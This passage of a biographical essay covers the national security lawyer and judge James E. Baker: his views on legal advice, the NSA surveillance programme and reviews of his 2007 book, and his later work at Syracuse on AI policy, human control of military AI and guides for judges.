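The argument that Congress had permitted the programme therefore looks weak, and the programme's legality depended mainly on whether the Constitution gives the president a power that Congress cannot regulate. The courts didn't settle that question. A federal judge in Michigan ruled the programme unconstitutional in 2006, but an appeals court threw out the ruling in July 2007 because the people suing could not show that the NSA had intercepted their calls.

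In his *Book review* (2007), the sociologist Mathieu Deflem wrote that Baker set out both sides, the president's authority to collect information for national security and the violations of FISA. Deflem found Baker careful throughout the book not to argue strongly for a particular policy. Baker explained to Roll Call that he had written as impartially as a judge and had tried to make clear where lawyers agreed and where they did not.

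The programme also exposes a weakness in the idea of appraisal. For about four years the public and most of Congress could not appraise it because they did not know it existed. Substantial outside review began with a leak to the press. Baker includes the media in the national security process, which accounts for the leak's role, but a president does not have to accept a safeguard that works only when an official breaks secrecy rules.

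### Law, legal policy and the lawyer's three duties

Baker distinguished between law and legal policy. A lawyer who tells the president what the law requires is giving legal advice, and one who also says which of the lawful options is wise is advising on legal policy. In the 2002 talk, Baker told military lawyers to do both by explaining what the client could legally do and what doing it would mean for the country's institutions.

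A lawyer might have believed that the president could act alone on the NSA programme and still have advised him to ask Congress to change FISA, because a power that both branches support is more likely to last. Bush eventually did ask, and the result was the Protect America Act of 2007. It allowed warrantless wiretapping of foreign intelligence targets outside the United States, according to a summary by the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group.

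The talk also contains Baker's fullest list of a national security lawyer's duties. He assumed that the lawyer should guide officials towards legal options, and he added three more duties. The first was to uphold process. Statutes and presidential orders require legal review of some decisions, but most legal advice depends on custom and personal relationships. Officials often prefer to keep lawyers out because they worry about secrecy, delay and what Baker called "lawyer creep", in which one legal question becomes seventeen and takes forty-three lawyers to answer. A lawyer who waits for an invitation will see only the papers that must have legal review, and will see them last, usually too late to point out the lasting consequences for institutions.

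The second duty was to educate officials before a crisis, as Baker had done before Kosovo. By 2002 he thought they also needed to understand the law of homeland security, including the limits on using soldiers as police. He considered the third duty, to the Constitution, the most important. He wanted lawyers to be "advocates for the Constitution and not just for their clients", and to hand it to their successors in as strong a position as they had found it. He said all this took moral courage, whether the answer was yes, no or, more often, something in between.

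Baker carried much of this into the last chapter of the book. *The JAG in the Arena*, an article by the Air Force lawyer Jason DeSon on the ethics of advising commanders, quotes both versions. The passage on moral courage is almost the same in each. In the talk, Baker told lawyers to follow their own honest reading of the Constitution, even if it was not what "we may want". In the book he replaced "we" with "policymakers", so the temptation now comes from the client. The book is also blunter about officials excluding lawyers. In 2002 Baker had described officials as reluctant to let lawyers in and prone to shortcuts under pressure. In 2007 he wrote that the process is sometimes "specifically designed to avoid the lawyer".

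At Baker's investiture as a judge, Janet Reno described how he had advised her in person. He would make the most forceful and accurate case he could for one position, pause, and then do the same for the other side. After another pause, he would tell her what he thought of the two arguments and where each was strong or flawed. The book presents both sides more reliably than it gives his own assessment of them. That suits a sitting judge who might have to rule on related questions, but readers learn less about his views than Reno did.

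### Deflem's criticisms, and how far Baker's texts answer them

Much of the published praise for *In the Common Defense* came from people Baker had worked with. Cambridge University Press's endorsements include ones from Reno and from William Cohen and Henry Shelton, who were secretary of defense and chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff during the Kosovo war. Independent assessments are scarce, which makes Deflem's review more valuable. He recommended the book to law students, government lawyers and policymakers, and admired the "professional humility" with which Baker described the lawyer's role, but he had three objections.

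Deflem thought Baker had taken over the official view of terrorism uncritically. The chapter on the threat, *Perilous Times*, is only five pages long. In it Baker wrote that al-Qaeda was trying to obtain weapons of mass destruction and that the jihadists' aims probably included destroying New York and Washington. He hedged in places, for instance about how far Iran's weapons programme had got. In *Homeland Security*, he included diplomacy aimed at the root causes of terrorism in his strategy, and three of his four opening threats concern the American response. But Deflem's objection is a good one, because a group that intends to get a bomb may not be able to build or buy one. Baker called the threat "perpetual, indefinite, endless, and not just long", and he used its permanence to explain why the president would stay at the centre of national security. A reader who thinks the danger smaller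 or more temporary has less reason to accept such broad executive authority.

Deflem also complained that Baker said little about how security agencies behave as organizations. This is only partly fair, since Baker wrote about improvised decision-making, the vice president's office, coordination with state and local governments, and the failures after Hurricane Katrina. But he did so as a lawyer who wanted to improve the process, while Deflem wanted to know how the agencies operate in practice, which may have little to do with their formal procedures. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the formal reviews failed to prevent, supports Deflem's point.

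Deflem's most serious objection was that Baker may have given the lawyer too narrow a role. If lawyers only guide and officials decide, the executive keeps "relatively unfettered discretionary authority". But the lawyer Baker described owes loyalty to the Constitution as well as to the client, insists on being heard at the highest level and sometimes says no. In a later interview with the National Academy of Public Administration, he also advised people starting out in public service never to value the job above their integrity, and never to stand aside while someone else acts unlawfully. Baker also counted Congress, the courts and the press as safeguards.

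The reply depends heavily on character. In the talk Baker did not say what lawyers should do once the president has heard their objection and overruled it, and he conceded that legal review means little unless the national security adviser wants it. Lawyers also need more than courage to know which answer is correct. William Dunn, in *Going Forward*, agreed with Michael Mukasey, Bush's last attorney general, that national security lawyers tend to swing between aggression and timidity. Dunn thought that identifiable pressures drive these swings and that competent lawyers have a duty to understand them. A bold lawyer in an aggressive period may approve too much and feel brave about it. Baker's best protection against this is his habit of arguing both sides, but that works only if the lawyer is present and the client will listen to the second argument.

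## AI and national security law at Syracuse

The institute that Baker took over in 2018 already trained people for government work. William Banks, a law professor, founded it at Syracuse University's College of Law in 2003 as the Institute for National Security and Counterterrorism (INSCT), in response to the attacks of September 2001. The university's Maxwell School of Citizenship and Public Affairs joined in the 2004–05 academic year, according to Syracuse University News.

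### What INSCT already did

Banks co-wrote a leading textbook on national security law and another on counterterrorism law. In 2007 INSCT began New Battlefields/Old Laws, a project examining how the older laws of war apply to fighting insurgents and terrorists. INSCT also helped publish the peer-reviewed *Journal of National Security Law & Policy*. By April 2013, 470 students had completed its programmes in national security law, security studies or postconflict reconstruction, according to SPL's *About the Institute for Security Policy and Law*.

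The AT&T Foundation gave INSCT $50,000 for cybersecurity research in 2004, as Syracuse University News reported in *SU College of Law awarded grant for cybersecurity research*. In 2015, INSCT began collaborating with NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, and the two held workshops on economic espionage and on human rights online.

In October 2019, a year after Baker arrived, INSCT became the Syracuse University Institute for Security Policy and Law (SPL). Conrad (2019), in *Newly Renamed Syracuse University Institute for Security Policy and Law Expands Mission*, explained that the old name no longer covered the institute's range of topics. Baker said the new name reflected the fact that security problems cross disciplines. The law school's dean, Craig Boise, was most excited about emerging technologies, the private practice of security, and diversity in the intelligence agencies.

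### The centaur and its dilemma

Baker gave his MIT talk, "A Dangerous Nonchalance", two months before Syracuse announced his appointment. In a footnote to *Artificial Intelligence, Law and National Security*, another scholar credited the talk with prompting an interest in AI. Baker developed the subject in lectures to military lawyers and then in *The Centaur's Dilemma*, which came out in December 2020 but is usually dated 2021. He wrote it for generalists and described it as what he would tell a senior official who wanted a briefing on AI and had time to listen.

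The Defense Department calls a team of person and machine a "centaur", after the creature in Greek myth that is half human and half horse. The machine adds speed and capacity, and the person adds judgement, strategy and intuition. The dilemma is how to get the benefit of AI "without losing control of the consequences". If officials slow the machine down so that a person can check its work, they may lose the speed that made it useful, but if they don't, it may do something nobody intended.

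How much an AI system should do on its own depends on its use. In *Promise and Peril*, a 2025 Dakota Digital Review article for legislators and citizens, Baker gave two extreme cases. A tool that defends a computer network works only if it can act instantly and on its own. But nobody in their right mind, he wrote, would let an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons, even though time would be short there too.

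Baker expected rival states with similar technology to compete for small advantages in speed, data or autonomy, and to take shortcuts on safety to get them. He thought the United States was unprepared for such a race. It had no agency in charge of national AI policy, and war colleges and think tanks had not yet given AI the attention they once gave nuclear doctrine.

Baker's book describes the AI systems of 2020, which were good at classifying data, recognizing patterns and weighing probabilities. He considered superintelligence an interesting philosophical question, but less urgent than the risks of an arms race or a misunderstood machine. The dilemma he describes doesn't depend on the technology of 2020, and it gets harder as systems become able to do more without help.

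### Settling the process before a crisis

Baker conceded that law never keeps up with technology, so he preferred laws that require good process and procedural checkpoints over laws that dictate results or regulate one technology as it stands today. For example, if Congress set an accuracy standard for one type of image-recognition software, the next type might make the standard meaningless. A law requiring a named official to test any such system and sign off on it before use would last longer.

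Baker wanted officials to design and practise the process in advance, and he proposed a new kind of Turing test for it. Alan Turing's original test measures whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. A government would pass Baker's version if it could decide at machine speed when necessary and at human speed when that is wiser.

Without such preparation, he argued, companies' separate decisions, lawsuits and emergencies would determine policy by default. He considered litigation a poor way to make public policy because it favours the interests of whoever happens to be in court.

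This applies his earlier view of process to AI, and it has the same weakness. The targeting reviews that failed to identify the Chinese embassy in Belgrade were also checkpoints. A required sign-off helps only if the person signing knows what to look for, which with AI often means knowing how the system behaves on data it was not trained on.

### The laws he would use

Baker expected the government to apply existing statutes to new problems until Congress wrote better ones, and he considered three existing statutes central. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act supports sanctions, export controls and asset freezes. The Invention Secrecy Act lets the government keep a patent application secret if publishing it would endanger national security. The Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War law, lets the president direct industrial resources to defence needs, help companies expand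 production and survey industry for information.

He emphasized the DPA most, calling it the government's broadest potential authority "to observe and regulate private AI for national security purposes". In the spring of 2020 he had argued in The New York Times and elsewhere for using it against Covid-19, and he later advised the Biden transition team on the same powers. In April 2021 he published *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a report on using an updated act to encourage AI development and help govern it. SPL's *Law & Policy of Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the report's argument that a public debate about the act would shape expectations of what the government might do and show where Congress needed to legislate.

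President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 used the DPA in much this way. It relied on the act's power to survey industry and required companies developing the most capable models to report how they protected those models from theft and cyberattack. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Baker's reading of the statute had proved practical, but a rule that rests on a president's use of an old law lasts only as long as presidents want it. Baker warned readers that his account of how officials might use a law was not advice that they should.

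### An AI-supported strike

Suppose a military unit uses AI to search drone video for mobile missile launchers. The system marks a truck on a farm road, and the commander has four minutes before the truck reaches a tunnel.

Baker starts from the Defense Department's policy that commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. A person "in the loop" must approve a strike, while a person "on the loop" watches the system act and can stop it. Baker thinks neither arrangement guarantees control, because operators may trust a machine too much or too little, or misunderstand its limits. A commander would need to know, for instance, whether a system trained on desert footage was now being used on images of wet farmland. In *Promise and Peril* Baker calls this mismatch "inappropriate deployment bias", and compares it to using American-trained driving software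 on British roads.

Baker wants the lawyer involved long before the four minutes begin. Defense Department rules require a legal review of any new weapon, including one that uses AI. The software in this example only finds targets, so it may not count as a weapon. In the book, Baker considers whether this duty of review could extend to security uses of AI in general. He considers the same for command responsibility, the doctrine that holds commanders responsible for failing to prevent crimes by their subordinates when they should have done so. A lawyer at the research stage could ask how often the software mistakes a fuel truck for a launcher and help write the conditions for using it. Timothy Litka, an Army lawyer who reviewed the book for the Air Force's legal corps, quotes Baker's warning that lawyers who arrive later have "fewer opportunities to ask the right questions". Baker also expected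 officials to keep out any lawyer who could not talk about AI, a new version of his complaint about late invitations to the meeting.

The record has to show who was responsible. *Promise and Peril* suggests that the law might require a designated official to certify that an autonomous system is safe, and a "red team" to try to make it fail, before anyone uses it in the real world. Baker's list of tools that legislators could copy also includes the automatic logs that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The act exempts national security systems, so a legislature would have to decide to extend the logging requirement to them. For the truck, a useful log would keep the video, the system's confidence in its identification, the rule in force and the name of whoever approved the strike.

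Legal review is harder when decisions must be made quickly. During the Kosovo campaign, Baker could ask the president to set a target aside until the review was finished. A commander with four minutes can perhaps check a few conditions agreed beforehand, but there is no time even for that when a system is shooting down incoming missiles. For such cases, Baker wrote that "pre-delegation to humans and to machines in the form of code is essential". The important human decision is then made months earlier by the people who write the rules, who cannot see the actual target. As a judge, Baker distrusted general rules made ahead of the facts. He accepts some here because machines act so fast, and his best safeguard is to make officials argue about the rules beforehand.

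### What the reviewers said

Bunnell (2022), in *Preparing National Security Officials for the Challenges of AI*, gave Baker's book a mostly favourable review. Steve Bunnell, a former general counsel of the Department of Homeland Security, valued it as a practical reference for officials. His main reservation was about Baker's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. Baker recommended studying how governments had built doctrine, command and control, and verification around those weapons. Bunnell pointed out that a leader facing a nuclear attack may have a few minutes to decide, while competing algorithms may act in nanoseconds. The comparison therefore helps more with peacetime agreements than with combat decisions. Bunnell also endorsed Baker's lesson that imperfect arms agreements can still reduce risk.

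Litka recommended the book to every practising lawyer, but said it contained "a lot more questions than it answers". W. Renn Gade, general counsel of the Defense Intelligence Agency, gave it four trench coats out of four in The Cipher Brief, an online security publication. He wanted a closer study of past negotiations over conventional weapons, including explosive remnants of war and cluster munitions. Baker had reviewed the UN talks on autonomous weapons only briefly.

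All three reviewers were government or military lawyers, the readers Baker had in mind, so they could judge whether the book would help them at work. Their approval is weaker evidence about the technology or about whether the military should want these systems.

### His view in 2025

By 2025 Baker was taking the prospect of more powerful AI more seriously. In *Promise and Peril* he reported that most commentators expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can move between many tasks on its own and outdo people at them, "in a matter of years if not days". He advised policymakers to consider red lines before anyone built it, because companies with a finished product would have a strong interest in avoiding limits. He still wrote that current models could not exercise subjective judgement, and that the best arrangement so far had always involved people and machines working together.

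In *Two Terribles*, Baker (2025) wrote for national security lawyers about the loss of American satellites and about biological weapons designed with AI. He called the article a "warning order", the notice a commander sends so that units can prepare for a mission. He found gaps in the law on biological research. The main federal policy on dangerous research covers work with federal funding, and university review boards generally look only at experiments on people and animals, so a privately funded laboratory altering a microbe could escape both.

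He told lawyers to work through the DPA section by section, imagine using its powers in an emergency, and find out who would object and why. He wanted them to check whether laboratories that run experiments for online customers know who those customers are. He also wanted agencies to practise making decisions together, because many of the people they would need, such as microbiologists and company executives, do not normally attend national security meetings.

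Deflem's objection to Baker's 2007 book also applies to Baker's account of the biological threat. He dates the age of bioterrorism to the Aum Shinrikyo cult's attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but the cult used sarin, a chemical weapon, after its attempts at biological attacks had failed. Baker argues that AI narrows the gap between wanting a biological weapon and being able to make one. He replied to sceptics that even a low probability deserves attention when the consequences could be extraordinary. That justifies preparation, but it doesn't establish how much a government should spend on it.

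### Guides for judges, officials and students

The institute's AI work began with a two-year grant in 2019. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, agreed to provide $500,000 for research on AI and national security law, ethics and policy. CSET was also new. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) records a recommended grant of $55 million over five years to launch it, under the heading "Potential Risks from Advanced AI".

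Baker wrote two of the resulting reports alone, the one on the DPA and *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, an introduction for policymakers. CSET published both in April 2021. The ethics guide starts from the problem that law may leave gaps or be too rigid where people need room to experiment. Baker's book discusses professional codes of conduct, review boards and corporate social responsibility as ways to fill such gaps.

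SPL and CSET also held a symposium in October 2020 on the law of armed conflict, ethics and national security decisions. It opened with an explanation of the technology for non-specialists. SPL's *National Security Law for the Coming AI Revolution* (2021) records the discussions, including a keynote session on lawyers and the law.

Some of Baker's publications on AI are written for judges. Baker, Syracuse law professor Laurie Hobart, and Matthew Mittelsteadt, then an AI policy fellow at SPL, wrote *AI for Judges* for CSET in 2021. In 2023 the same three produced a guide for the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts. The Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy and Technology, where Baker is a non-resident fellow, gives its title as *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence for Federal Judges*. Baker and Hobart then wrote the AI chapter in the fourth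 edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), which judges consult when assessing technical testimony. In *The Centaur's Dilemma*, Baker had already asked whether an AI result could help establish probable cause for a search, and whether a defendant could question the person who wrote an algorithm.

*Promise and Peril* has the clearest instructions for a reader. Baker tells anyone who makes rules for AI, commands people who use it or uses it personally to begin with four questions:

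1. What is the AI use case?
2. What is AI better at in that case?
3. What are humans better at?
4. What are humans better at when a machine helps them?

A state legislator, for example, may have to decide whether police can use facial recognition. The software can compare one photograph with millions of others, which no detective could do, but a detective can check an alibi. The two may work well together if police treat the software's results as leads, because such systems usually return several possible matches.

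Baker would next have the legislator ask about bias and data, including whether the developers trained the system on faces like those of the local population and whether it could be matching the backgrounds of photographs. He would compare the system's errors with those of an unaided detective, since people are biased too. He offers the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and a vetoed California bill as an "à la carte menu" of possible rules. The legislator could take a testing requirement from one and a prohibition from another, then choose among a statute, an executive order, a tax or insurance incentive, and a voluntary standard.

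The method makes it harder to approve or ban a technology without thinking about its use. Legislators still depend on others for the facts, because answering the second question honestly requires test results, and the developer or the police may be the only ones who have them.

According to Syracuse University College of Law, Baker also teaches a course on AI, synthetic biology and global security, along with courses on intelligence law, national security ethics, negotiation and leadership. He gives thirty to forty talks a year. SPL's *James E. Baker Publications* lists federal judges, Air Force lawyers and students at the National Intelligence University among the audiences for his talks on AI.

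### How far Baker shaped the institute

Baker's influence at Syracuse is easiest to trace in AI. He brought the subject from MIT and IARPA, and he was the principal investigator on the CSET grant. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA while Baker was advising it. That connection probably helped Syracuse win the grant, though it isn't proof. Baker had given the MIT talk before CSET existed, so he didn't get the topic from the funder.

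INSCT's practitioner orientation predates Baker's appointment. In 2012 it held a two-day seminar with the American Bar Association, where academics and practitioners discussed "training future practitioners" (Syracuse University News, 2012). When Syracuse announced his appointment, Baker said INSCT's "hands-on national security academics" had attracted him (GlobeNewswire, 2018). He promised to continue its existing work and expand its sponsored programmes. Boise offered the kind of praise deans usually give new directors, saying Baker was in a position to transform how people studied and taught the subject. According to SPL's own history, Banks's expertise was the foundation of its work in national security.

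Baker joined the editorial board of INSCT's journal in 2012. He also belonged to the bar association's national security committee, one of the institute's main partners, long before he chaired it. Any similarity between his outlook and SPL's programme could therefore come from the circle of lawyers and officials to which he and the institute already belonged.

Baker's colleagues did much of the rest of the work. INSCT's *Annual Report 2016* (2016) lists Robert Murrett, a retired vice admiral who had directed naval intelligence, as deputy director and Corri Zoli as director of research. Both still held those posts after the institute changed its name. Murrett and Baker led a project to recruit and educate a more diverse group of students for intelligence careers, with Murrett as leader and Baker as co-leader. Its award of up to $1.5 million over five years was the largest that SPL announced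 in 2019. Hobart is jointly credited for all three publications for judges. Mittelsteadt's report, *AI Verification* (2021), proposed technical ways for inspectors to check whether a country was obeying an arms control agreement on AI. Baker's book had approached the same problem through the history of nuclear, biological and chemical treaties.

Under Baker, the institute has also worked on subjects that have little to do with AI. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it built a network of scholars, universities and civil society groups that now extends from Norway to Georgia. Baker has written for Ukrainian officials on military justice, recruitment and the treatment of veterans, which are closer to his experience as a Marine and a military judge than anything covered by the CSET grant.
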